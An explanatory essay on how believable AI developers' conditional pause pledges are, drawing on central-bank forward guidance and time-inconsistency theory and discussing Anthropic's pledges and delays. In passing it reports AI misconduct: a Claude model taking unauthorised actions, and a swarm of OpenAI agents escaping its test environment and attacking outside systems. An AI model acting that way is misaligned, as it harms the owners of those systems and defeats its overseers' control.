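# Conditional Pledges to Pause AI Development: What Makes Them Believable When the Triggers Are Vague

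## What is a conditional pause pledge?

A conditional pause pledge is an AI developer's public promise to slow, delay or stop developing or deploying its systems if a stated condition is met. Since 2023, several of the companies that build the most capable models have made such pledges, mostly in safety policies that they publish and revise themselves, and occasionally in essays by their chief executives. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much to trust a pledge when its condition is vague.

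Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave a recent example. At the end of November 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. After the last point he added, in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

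### The parts of a pledge

A complete pledge of this kind has five parts. The trigger is the condition or date that brings the promised action into force. The action is what the developer promises to do, and the exit condition is what must be true before the action ends. The judge decides whether the trigger or the exit condition has been met. The penalty is what the developer suffers if it breaks the pledge. Amodei's ten words include a trigger, an action and, by implication, a judge, but no exit condition or penalty.

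The trigger is a change of mind, which nobody outside Anthropic can observe. It is also narrower than it looks, because the belief in question is only that building AI safely is *possible*. Anthropic could find its newest model dangerous and its own methods inadequate, and still believe that someone with more time could do the job properly. Read literally, the trigger would not have fired. Anthropic also has a motive to keep the belief. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, remarks in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei "has to take this position", because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI itself in order to pull the rest of the industry towards better safety practice. The belief may be true, and Amodei may hold it for excellent reasons, but outsiders know that the company has a great deal to lose by giving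 it up.

They also disagree about whether it is true. Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* quotes the same sentence in full but recommends the opposite, that developers pause AI research and development as soon as possible, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and has seen much the same public evidence as Amodei. The trigger is very vague, since informed observers can see the same facts and disagree about whether it has been met.

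The action, "stop", is vague because Anthropic trains new models, researches how to improve them and sells access to existing ones, and it could halt any of these without the others. The pledge also has no exit condition. Presumably the company could start again once it recovered its old belief, but Amodei does not mention what evidence would justify doing so.

The judge in Amodei's sentence is "we", meaning Anthropic. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks more of any company that says it can halt its own work. The company should be able to say who inside it can stop a training run, what triggers that decision, and whether the stop would hold if competitors carried on. An acceptable answer contains a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested in front of independent observers. Amodei's sentence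 contains none of the four. The paper calls an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact". Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and part of their work is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. They might well catch a broken security rule, but it is harder to see how they would establish that management had stopped believing something.

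The promise also has no stated penalty, so Anthropic would lose standing with its staff, its customers and the legislators it lobbies if it broke it. The sentence is an aside in an essay mostly about legislation, though, and the same essay makes a far more exact commitment to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

### If-then commitments and safety frameworks

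Most pause pledges have more structure than Amodei's aside. They usually take the form of an if-then commitment, an idea Holden Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the form this way: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also commits to delaying deployment or development, where necessary, until the mitigations are ready.

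Karnofsky's example concerns weapons of mass destruction. Suppose a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store its weights (the numerical parameters that in effect make up the model) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must neither deploy nor keep the model. He adds that in practice this probably means pausing development earlier, at the first signs that the dangerous ability is near. Testers cannot ask novices to build a real weapon, so they give the model easier tasks, such as biology questions, and treat a good score as a reason to act before the danger is certain.

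The trigger in this design is an ability of the model rather than a belief of its developer, so someone can at least try to measure it. The pause begins only if the safeguards are late and ends when they are in place, so a developer that prepares in time never pauses. The design does not specify who judges compliance or what the penalty is for breaking the commitment. A company that adopts such a commitment voluntarily judges its own compliance, whereas a regulator that imposed one could inspect the company and fine it.

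Developers set out their if-then commitments in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025.

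The promised actions differ a good deal. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI would halt further development of a model at its "critical" level until safeguards reached a matching standard. Meta would withhold a "high" risk model from release and stop developing a "critical" one. Amazon promised only not to deploy a model publicly without appropriate mitigations. Nvidia's highest risk level required a detailed risk assessment approved by an independent committee, but not a pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 10 per cent for its policy on pausing development, because the company would delay or withhold deployment until it had dealt with the risks but set no threshold for stopping development. Bengio and colleagues also note that outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies comply, partly because the frameworks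 are new and no standard audit exists.

### Pausing, delaying, withholding and pacing

People use the word "pause" for many things in public debate, so it helps to distinguish four actions. A pause interrupts work already under way. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. A delay moves the start of something to a later date. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also put off its next pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, until at least January, while its other research continues.

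A developer that refuses to deploy a model keeps it from customers but may still use it internally and train its successor. This weakens the precaution now that models do much of the work of building better models. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate of progress without stopping it. The term became common with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it.

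AI's much faster progress, driven mainly by models helping to build their successors, had moved him, as had an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. His essay appeared on the morning of 12 September 2026, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three other AI leaders responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the laboratory formerly known as xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

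The rivals' agreement was striking, but none of them made a conditional pause pledge. They backed going slower now, with no trigger and no stated speed. Berkowitz wondered whether the four meant the same thing by "slow" and pointed to a motive beyond safety, since Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a compulsory pause and a voluntary slowdown might spare the industry a harsher one. Altman did join Amodei in promising access for embedded evaluators, which others can at least check.

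### Promises about interest rates

Central banks have much longer experience of this kind of talk. A central bank's policy interest rate is the short-term rate that it sets or steers, roughly what banks pay to borrow money overnight. When the economy is weak, the central bank cuts this rate to encourage households and firms to borrow and spend more. It has little room to cut once the rate is near zero, because a rate far below zero would lead savers to switch to banknotes, which pay no interest but lose nothing either. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reached that point in December 2008, when it cut its rate to between 0 and 0.25 per cent during a deep recession.

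When a central bank's interest rate is near zero, it has to rely much more on forward guidance to lower borrowing costs. Forward guidance is a public statement by a central bank about the future path of its interest rate or its asset purchases. It can affect borrowing today because people take out mortgages and business loans for years at a time, and the rate on a long loan depends on where lenders expect the short-term rate to go. As a first approximation, the rate on a two-year loan is the average of this year's short-term rate and the one lenders expect next year. If the rate is 0 today and lenders expect 2 per cent next year, the two-year loan costs about 1 per cent. If the central bank persuades them that next year's rate will also be 0, the rate on the two-year loan falls towards 0, and borrowing becomes cheaper today even though the bank has not changed its current rate.

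Such a statement can be a forecast or a promise. Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans, Jonas Fisher and Alejandro Justiniano, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, called these Delphic and Odyssean guidance in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012). In Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, the bank describes how it expects the economy to develop and what it will probably do in response. In Odyssean guidance, the bank promises to do something even when it would rather not. The name refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

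Since January 2012, the Federal Reserve has published a chart showing the interest rate that each of its policymakers thinks appropriate for the coming years. The chart is Delphic. The policymakers revise their figures every few months, and no one accuses them of breaking their word. A rule that Evans proposed in 2011 is Odyssean. The Federal Reserve would promise to keep its rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7 per cent or the outlook for inflation rose above 3 per cent. Since it aims for inflation of 2 per cent, it would have been promising to keep its rate near zero when it would ordinarily raise it.

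Listeners who mistake a promise for a forecast, or the reverse, can react in the wrong direction. When a central bank announces that interest rates will stay low for years, people who hear a forecast may conclude that the bank expects a long slump, and spend less, while people who hear a promise to keep rates low after the recovery has begun have a reason to borrow and spend now.

### Forecast or oath?

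Pause pledges have the same ambiguity, and people in AI have used the same image for it. Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, contained a commitment to pause. The company dropped it in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and later joined Anthropic and led the revision, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He conceded that the old text easily gave the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that the company had always kept the right to revise it, and said he had thought of it as a first version. A reader who replied on LessWrong recalled being told by Anthropic employees, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy did bind them to a mast.

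Amodei's sentence of November 2026 reads most naturally as Delphic. A company that had concluded that safe AI was impossible would presumably want to stop, so he was only predicting what it would do anyway. But a developer might reach that conclusion and still prefer to continue, reasoning that less careful rivals would build the technology regardless. The sentence would then matter only as an Odyssean promise, a commitment to stop when the company would rather not. A pledge tied to a capability threshold can conflict with a developer's preferences even if the developer believes safe AI is possible. A test result may cross the threshold while managers are confident that their model is harmless and customers are waiting for it.

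A legislator who interprets the pledge as an oath may see less need for a law, and a researcher may take a job at the company because of it. If the company meant the pledge as a forecast, both have relied on a promise it didn't make.

An AI developer that pledges a conditional pause faces the same difficulty as a central bank that says in advance what it will do. Each promises an action it may not want to take when the time comes, perhaps because of what economists call time inconsistency, and the public can judge the promise only by the promiser's words and past conduct. The parallel is not exact. A government agency publishes the unemployment rate, whereas an AI developer usually runs the decisive tests itself. Unlike an AI developer, the Federal Reserve also has no rival ready to take its place if it keeps its word.

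## Why would a developer break a promise it meant?

A developer can sincerely promise to pause and later prefer to carry on, even if nothing unforeseen has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best plan to follow when the time comes. The standard account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which includes patents as one of its examples.

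A government that wants new medicines promises inventors a patent, which is a temporary monopoly. A chemist believes the promise, spends ten years on research and finds a useful drug. The monopoly now only keeps the price high, so a government choosing the best policy from that point on would cancel the patent and let anyone make the drug. Other chemists would notice and stop looking for drugs. Kydland and Prescott remark that few people would seriously consider cancelling patents on these grounds. Instead, before the research begins, people weigh the encouragement to inventors against the high prices to decide how long a patent should last.

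The government in this story need not be greedy, careless or shortsighted. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stresses that the problem arises even when a government wants exactly what its citizens want and no unforeseen shock occurs. An official who cancels the patent may have taken the whole future into account, but she leaves out the chemist's decision ten years earlier, which depended on what the chemist expected her to do and which she can no longer influence.

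In another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government announces that it will not build dams or levees to protect houses on a flood plain, hoping that nobody will settle there. People don't believe it and build anyway, because they know that once the houses are there, the government will think them worth protecting, and it does. A pause pledge can fail in either way. Staff and legislators may rely on it and then see the developer carry on, or they may expect this from the start and ignore the pledge.

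### The arithmetic of a broken promise

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduced the problem to a formula that a reader can work through by hand. The public first forms an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and agrees wages and loans on that basis. The central bank then chooses actual inflation, π. Its loss, which it wants to make as small as possible, is

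(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster than inflation itself. The second is the benefit of inflation being higher than people expected. If prices rise faster than wages, labour becomes cheaper for firms and they hire more. The government also gains, because the money it owes is worth less. The US public debt was around $1 trillion in 1981, and Barro and Gordon estimated that each percentage point of surprise inflation cut its real value by about $10 billion. The numbers a and b are the weights the bank gives to the harm and the benefit.

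The public forms its expectation of inflation, πᵉ, before the bank chooses actual inflation, π. A little more inflation adds to the harm at the rate aπ and to the benefit at the rate b, so the bank raises inflation until aπ = b, or π = b/a. The public can work this out too, so it expects b/a from the start. The surprise is then zero, and the loss is (a/2)(b/a)² = b²/(2a).

If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, and everyone knew it, both terms would be zero and so would the loss. But if the public expects zero and the bank then chooses b/a, it suffers the same harm, b²/2a, but gains b²/a from the surprise. Its loss is then −b²/2a, which is a net gain. The last column of the table uses a = 1 and b = 2, so b/a is 2 per cent inflation.

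| The public expects | The bank delivers | Loss | Loss if a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b/a | b/a | b²/2a | 2 |
| 0 | b/a | −b²/2a | −2 |
| b/a | 0 | b²/a | 4 |

Breaking a believed promise beats keeping it by 2, a difference that Barro and Gordon call the temptation. Because the public can do the same sum, it will not believe a bare promise of zero inflation, and the bank ends up with a loss of 2 when it could have had none. (That is the result when the game lasts one round. A bank that faces the same public repeatedly also has a reputation to protect.)

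The bottom row follows from the same formula and shows why good intentions are not enough for the bank. If the public expects 2 per cent inflation and the bank delivers zero, wages have risen too fast, firms hire less, and the loss is 4. A developer that honours a pledge nobody believed is in much the same position, because it takes the full loss from pausing without ever having benefited from being trusted.

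### A promise that comes due after the recovery

In Barro and Gordon's model the promise must be kept almost immediately, whereas a pause pledge may not be triggered for years. The closest monetary parallel is Eggertsson and Woodford's *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2003), which studies a central bank that has cut its interest rate to zero and needs to cut further.

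In their simulation, a shock makes people so reluctant to spend that the economy would stay at its normal capacity only with an interest rate of −2 per cent after inflation, compared with 4 per cent in ordinary times. The shock has a one in ten chance of ending each quarter. If the central bank aims for zero inflation and always does what is best from that moment on, output falls 14 per cent below capacity and prices fall at 10 per cent a year until the shock ends. Falling prices make matters worse, because even a borrower who pays no interest has to repay in money that buys more than it did when they borrowed it.

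The bank can avoid most of this by promising to keep its rate low after the shock ends. If the shock lasts 15 quarters, the best plan is to hold the rate at zero for another five, although a bank that had made no promise would return to 4 per cent immediately. Because people expect the easy credit to last, they spend more during the shock, and the slump largely disappears.

By the time the economy recovers, the promise has had its effect. Keeping the rate at zero for five more quarters can't make the past slump milder, and it will overheat the economy and push inflation above the bank's target, so the bank would like to raise the rate. If the public foresees this, the promise is useless from the start, an outcome Eggertsson and Woodford describe as "much inferior". They trace the problem back to Kydland and Prescott.

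### What the developer has already collected

A developer also gets much of the benefit of a pledge before having to act on it. Worried engineers join, customers come to trust the developer, and legislators drop plans for a compulsory pause. By the time the trigger is met, perhaps years later, the engineers have already built the model and the bill has died. Breaking the pledge can lose the developer some of this goodwill, since engineers can resign and legislators can take up the issue again, but the developer will already have benefited in the meantime.

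An example with invented figures shows how a sincere developer can change its mind. Suppose the trust that a pledge brings is worth 5 to the developer, and the trigger has a one in ten chance of ever firing. If it fires, the developer will lose 30 by stopping but avoid harms that it values at 10, for a net loss of 20. When the developer announces the pledge, fully intending to keep it, the pledge is worth 5 − (0.1 × 20), or 3, which is better than making no pledge. Once the trigger fires, the developer has already gained the 5 and would lose 20 by stopping, so it would now rather carry on, even though its pledge was sincere. Anyone who had known these figures would have predicted this and would not have fully trusted the pledge.

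A developer gives up the most by stopping just when its pledge requires it to, because most dangerous abilities are valuable ones in the wrong hands. A model that can find unknown software flaws for a criminal can also find them for a bank that will pay well for help repairing its systems. Developers also use their best models to help build the next ones, so a halt sets their research back further when the model is better. A company could shelve a weak model with little loss, but weak models don't call for a pledge. Eggertsson and Woodford's central bank is in a similar position, since its promise becomes hard to keep only once the economy has recovered.

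The danger also rises with the model's ability, and a developer that bore all the harm might well decide to stop. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company. The central bank in Barro and Gordon's model has the same preferences as a typical citizen and is still tempted to break its promise. A developer faces the same temptation and also has an ordinary conflict of interest.

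How much a developer loses by stopping also depends on how long the pause lasts. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes two ways in which a company can slow down alone. One is "burning a lead", in which the company spends its head start on safety work without falling behind. The other is "dropping out of the race", which means slowing down or stopping even though others will overtake it. Carlsmith points out that a company that drops out could put more of its resources into safety research, but it would lose its place at the frontier. Eggertsson and Woodford's bank knows roughly what it has promised, which in their example is five quarters of low rates. A developer whose pledge has no exit condition cannot tell whether it has promised to burn a lead or to drop out of the race until it is some way into the pause.

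### Changed incentives, new information and bad faith

Time inconsistency is only one explanation when a developer continues development after a trigger is met. Suppose a test finds that a new model gives novices real help towards making a biological weapon. The developer's framework calls for a halt, but the developer keeps training.

The developer's incentives may have changed. When it made the pledge, it knew that a test might one day show that a model had reached the level that calls for a pause. But by the time that happens, the developer has already benefited from the pledge, and now it has to bear the burden of pausing.

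Or it may have learned something that makes the pause unwise, even in the view of the people who relied on the pledge. Its biologists might discover that the model's instructions contain an error that would defeat any novice, so the score overstated the danger. Carlsmith argues that learning more about the risk of losing control of AI, and about the wider situation, can also make the kinds of restraint that are actually available unwise on balance, even while substantial risk remains. In Kydland and Prescott's theory, new information is not the source of the problem, because a plan can specify from the outset what to do in each circumstance. If a pledge names the findings that would release the developer, it can act on those findings and still keep its word.

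The remaining possibility is that the developer never meant to pause. In that case, the pledge was easy to make and earned the developer trust, and the developer expected either that the trigger would never be met or that it could argue its way out of pausing.

These explanations deserve very different reactions, but outsiders cannot tell them apart from conduct alone. In Barro and Gordon's formula, a bank that lied from the start and an honest bank that gave in to temptation choose the same inflation and get the same gain. With a developer, outsiders see that training has continued and read a statement giving the reasons. The statement will almost certainly cite new information, because that is the only respectable explanation of the three. The developer will usually have some to cite, since the field moves so fast that a few months will turn up at least one finding in favour of continuing.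 To know whether the finding changed the decision or only helped justify it, an outsider would need the internal test results and a record of the argument over them.

Even a developer's managers may not know whether they would keep the promise. Someone who stands to lose a lot from a pause will tend to sincerely overrate weak evidence for continuing. Eggertsson and Woodford touch on a milder version of this problem when they note that a central bank knows more about its own resolve than the public does. They suspect that a bank's main difficulty may be making its commitment visible, more than resisting temptation.

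Outsiders have a few clues to whether a developer changed its pledge because of new information or because of the cost of pausing. If new information drives the changes, some of them should tighten the pledge, because some of the information should be a reason for more caution. A developer that loosens its pledge whenever a threshold comes near is more likely to be responding to the cost. An explanation is also more believable if the developer gives it before it has the test result, when it has less reason to invent one. But a pattern takes several revisions to show, so there may not be one the first time a trigger is met.

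### Do central banks really cheat?

Some economists who know central banks well think the theory describes a problem those banks do not have. In *Monetary Policy Today* (2006), Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, left time consistency and the resulting bias towards inflation off his list of issues facing central banks. He considered that debate over, "although others may disagree".

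Bennett McCallum argued for the same view. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he denied that a central bank must produce too much inflation merely because nothing binds it. He gave his reasons in *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?* (1996). He accepted that central bankers feel the temptation, and suggested that the Federal Reserve would prefer average unemployment of 4 to 4.5 per cent to 5.5 or 6 per cent if this brought no inflation. But he argued that thoughtful central bankers realise they cannot systematically fool the public, so they refrain from regular inflation surprises even though no law or contract compels them to. Mervyn King of the Bank of England, whose paper McCallum was discussing, had reached the same conclusion by assuming that central bankers have no wish to push unemployment below its sustainable level.

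The record supports them only in part. McCallum himself pointed out that from 1974 until late 1980 the Federal Reserve kept its rate at least 3 percentage points below the one that a standard formula, the Taylor rule, would have set. He put this down to error, since some important central banks had not yet decided that inflation depended on monetary policy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that the high inflation of those years might instead simply reflect policymakers' inability to commit themselves. Economists have had decades to study the episode, with far better data than anyone has about AI companies, and they can still explain it either as a mistake or as giving in to temptation.

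The Academy also traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to Kydland and Prescott's research. The good conduct that Blinder could take for granted in 2006 may therefore owe something to institutions that governments had redesigned with this problem in mind. The problem still exists. In 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted average inflation targeting, which aims for inflation that averages 2 per cent over time, so a spell below 2 per cent could lead to a spell above it. Jia and Wu (2023), in *Average inflation targeting*, show that a central bank gains when the public believes such an announcement, but then does better by returning to its ordinary target. They quote Lael Brainard, a Federal Reserve governor, who said in 2020 that time consistency was one reason a strict averaging rule would be hard to carry out.

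McCallum's reassuring argument applies poorly to AI developers. His central banker doesn't cheat because she would gain nothing by it on average, since she faces the same public every month and it soon corrects its expectations. A developer may meet a particular trigger only once. If it continues development and the model gives it a lasting lead, the public's later disbelief will not take that lead away. King's version fits even worse because it requires a developer that doesn't want to continue, and a company with investors to repay usually will want to.

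Part of the objection still holds, because people with strong incentives to break their word often keep it. Anthropic suspended some of its training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, which must have cost it something. But a few weeks cost far less than an open-ended halt on a company's best model. McCallum was also defending the ordinary restraint that central banks practice every month. A pause pledge is more like the promise that Eggertsson and Woodford recommend, which a bank might need to make once in a generation.

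## Is a date more believable than a condition?

Between August 2011 and December 2015, the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero and told the public how long this would last in three different ways. It first named a date, then an unemployment rate, and finally just the kinds of evidence it would weigh. The three versions can be compared because the same institution was making much the same promise during the same slow recovery. The low rate was already in force, so the dates and numbers applied only to ending it. A pause pledge also needs a trigger for starting, so its author has to choose between a date and a condition for both the start and the end of the pause.

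### The Federal Reserve's three versions

Until August 2011, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Federal Reserve's target interest rate, had said only that the rate would probably stay exceptionally low "for an extended period". In the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2011), the committee replaced that phrase with a date, writing that it "currently anticipates" conditions that would warrant exceptionally low rates "at least through mid-2013". Three of the ten voters dissented because they preferred the old phrase.

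Anyone could check the new wording against a calendar, and a firm taking out a two-year loan now had some idea of the short-term rate for nearly the whole period. But the committee had not explained whether the date was a forecast or a promise. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists discuss policy, gave at least two possible readings. One was that the committee was simply being more open, which would make the date a Delphic forecast. The date could also have been an Odyssean promise to hold the rate down even if the recovery came early, but "anticipates" is a word a forecaster would use. The committee also did not say what it would do if the economy picked up in 2012.

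The Federal Reserve moved the date to late 2014 in January 2012 (Federal Reserve, 2012) and to mid-2015 that September (Federal Reserve, 2012). People who had planned around mid-2013 had no cause to complain, because "at least" allowed for a longer period. But they could not tell from a new date alone whether the committee had become more pessimistic about the economy or more willing to keep interest rates low. Jeffrey Lacker, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, dissented both times and preferred to name no period.

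In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the date in its interest-rate guidance with numerical conditions. It expected to keep the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 per cent, it projected inflation of no more than 2.5 per cent one to two years ahead, and the public's longer-term inflation expectations stayed steady. It would also consider other information. The Washington Times (2012) reported that Ben Bernanke, then the chairman, called 6.5 per cent a threshold at which the committee would consider raising the rate, so a rise would not follow automatically.

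According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*, Bernanke explained that the Fed's old date and new threshold both pointed to a rate rise in 2015 on the committee's forecasts. They differed in what would happen if the forecasts turned out wrong. If unemployment fell unexpectedly fast, a trader relying on the date had to guess whether the committee would stick to mid-2015, while a trader relying on the threshold could expect an earlier rise without waiting for an announcement.

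The forecasts turned out wrong. By March 2014 unemployment had already fallen to 6.7 per cent, but inflation was lower than the committee had expected and nobody on the committee thought the economy had recovered. In December 2013 it had tried to fix the promise by adding that the interest rate would probably stay near zero "well past the time" when unemployment dropped below 6.5 per cent. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve (2014) dropped the number and said it would instead look at "a wide range of information", including measures of the labour market, inflation and financial conditions. It insisted that its intentions had not changed.

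Janet Yellen, the new chair, explained why the committee had dropped its unemployment threshold in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014). The threshold had told people when the committee would not raise interest rates, and they now wanted to know how it would decide after that. She added that the committee had never thought the unemployment rate enough to describe the labour market. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it counts part-time workers who want full-time jobs, then 5 per cent of the labour force, as employed.

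The new wording was harder to use. A reporter asked whether it conveyed any information, since it didn't indicate how the committee would weigh unemployment against inflation. Another asked how long the "considerable" period would be between the end of the bank's bond purchases and the first rate rise. Yellen replied that the term was hard to define but probably meant "something on the order of around six months", and CNNMoney (2014) reported that the answer spooked investors. Narayana Kocherlakota, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, voted against the change because he thought it weakened the committee's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 per cent. He had also dissented in 2011, when he preferred "an extended period" to a date.

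The bond purchases ended in October 2014. The first rate rise came in December 2015, nearly fourteen months later, when unemployment was 5 per cent. The Federal Reserve therefore honoured every version of its guidance. It did not raise the rate before any of the three dates or while unemployment was above 6.5 per cent.

The Federal Reserve's good record is weak evidence about whether a date or a condition binds better, because its committee never had to do anything it disliked. Yellen said in March 2014 that inflation had been so low that the committee had not yet faced a choice between its two goals. A bank that wants low rates anyway will keep a promise of low rates however it is worded. Other central banks were less successful. Unemployment fell quickly towards the Bank of England's threshold within months, and the Reserve Bank of Australia raised rates well before the 2024 date it had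 given.

### What the wording did to expectations

In 2013, the economist Matthew Raskin studied the American dates. He used the prices of interest-rate contracts to infer how traders' expectations moved when economic figures came out better or worse than forecast. He concluded that the date announced in August 2011 had meaningfully changed traders' beliefs about how the committee would respond to news.

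Femia, Friedman and Sack, also writing in 2013, used a survey of primary dealers, the financial firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The dealers had been given a date, and from it they inferred a condition, that the committee would wait for lower unemployment before it raised the rate. People who hear a date apparently infer why the promiser chose it, and that shapes what they expect if things change.

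The broadest comparison is by Ehrmann, Gaballo, Hoffmann and Strasser (2019), who measured how strongly interest rates on bonds reacted to economic news under forward guidance in several countries. Guidance generally made rates react less, as one would hope if people believed it, but guidance that gave a near date made them react more.

They explain this with a model in which traders learn about the future from the central bank's announcement and from market prices, which reflect each trader's private research. When the bank names a date, traders rely on it and put less weight on their own research, so prices carry less information. A precise enough announcement more than makes up for this loss, but a date only a few quarters away may not be precise enough, because it leaves open what happens next. In that case, traders who now learn little from prices respond more strongly to each new statistic.

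An AI developer's short pause could have a similar effect. If journalists, staff and outside evaluators treat an announced six-week delay as settling the matter, they may look less closely at the company and then overreact to the next leak. Nobody has tested this, and no market price shows what outsiders expect. The three studies also measure whether people listened to the central bank, not whether it would have kept its word when it had reason not to.

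### Easy to check or able to adapt

No one has to judge whether a date has arrived, and anyone who can observe the promiser's actions can tell whether they waited until then. But the promiser has to guess how long the trouble will last when announcing the date, and the date does not change if the guess is bad. The committee's first guess, mid-2013, was two and a half years too early.

A condition adjusts the timing of a promised action automatically as the facts come in, but someone has to measure it and decide whether the measure still indicates what it was chosen to indicate. The Federal Reserve's thresholds for unemployment and inflation differed in who did the measuring. An outside agency measured unemployment, but the inflation limit applied to the committee's own projection, so the committee judged whether its own condition had been met. Most conditions that AI developers have offered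 are like the inflation limit, because the developer making the promise also judges whether the condition has been met.

If a developer is equally determined to keep either promise, a date should be somewhat more believable than a condition, because the developer can't quietly break it by reinterpreting the evidence. But a developer that expects outsiders to check has a reason to choose a date that is easy to keep, and will prefer a two-week pause to a two-year one. Outsiders therefore have to ask how much a dated promise achieves as well as whether the developer will honour it.

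### Fourteen days and six weeks

Amodei announced two measures with time limits in his essay of 30 November 2026. One is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable. He called the wait an experiment and a first small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors.

The 14-day wait combines a condition with a date. Its length is exact, but its trigger, a new frontier model, is open to argument. Anthropic must decide whether a model advances the frontier, and whether a piece of research aims at better capabilities or at something else, such as safety. It must also decide when training ends and the wait starts, which isn't obvious for a model that it keeps refining after the main training run. And because Anthropic has not said how long the experiment itself will run, it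 could drop the wait after one model without breaking its word.

The other measure delays Anthropic's next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. The company would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Much like "at least through mid-2013", "at least six weeks" sets a minimum length and leaves the company in control of the real exit condition, a higher standard of alignment and security.

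The delay had already begun when Amodei published the essay, which makes it more believable than a promise about the future, but outsiders still cannot easily confirm it. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter asked how anyone could tell the delay from a natural gap in the training cycle. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought an insider would expose a fake delay. The Federal Reserve did not have this problem because everyone can see the interest rate. An AI company's date is easy to check only if someone can see both what its computers are doing and what they would otherwise have done.

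Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for models with "significantly greater capabilities", four to six times the 14 days Anthropic has committed to. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that Anthropic should adopt the longer period without waiting for its competitors. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models remain before control is lost, the 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, assuming no progress during them.

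The AI Futures Project has published estimates based on its own model of how AI progress will speed up. Lifland gives figures for the waits and the delay. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the estimate for a cap on computing power, or compute.

| Measure | When it ends | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the speed-up | 14 days after each frontier model | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all white-collar work, about 4 weeks |
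| 60 to 90 day wait for every model improvement, from January 2027 | 60 to 90 days after each improvement | About 2 months later; 3.5 to 5 months |
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | January 2027 or later | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | When the company or the law lifts it | The intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of AI-driven progress, comes about a year later |
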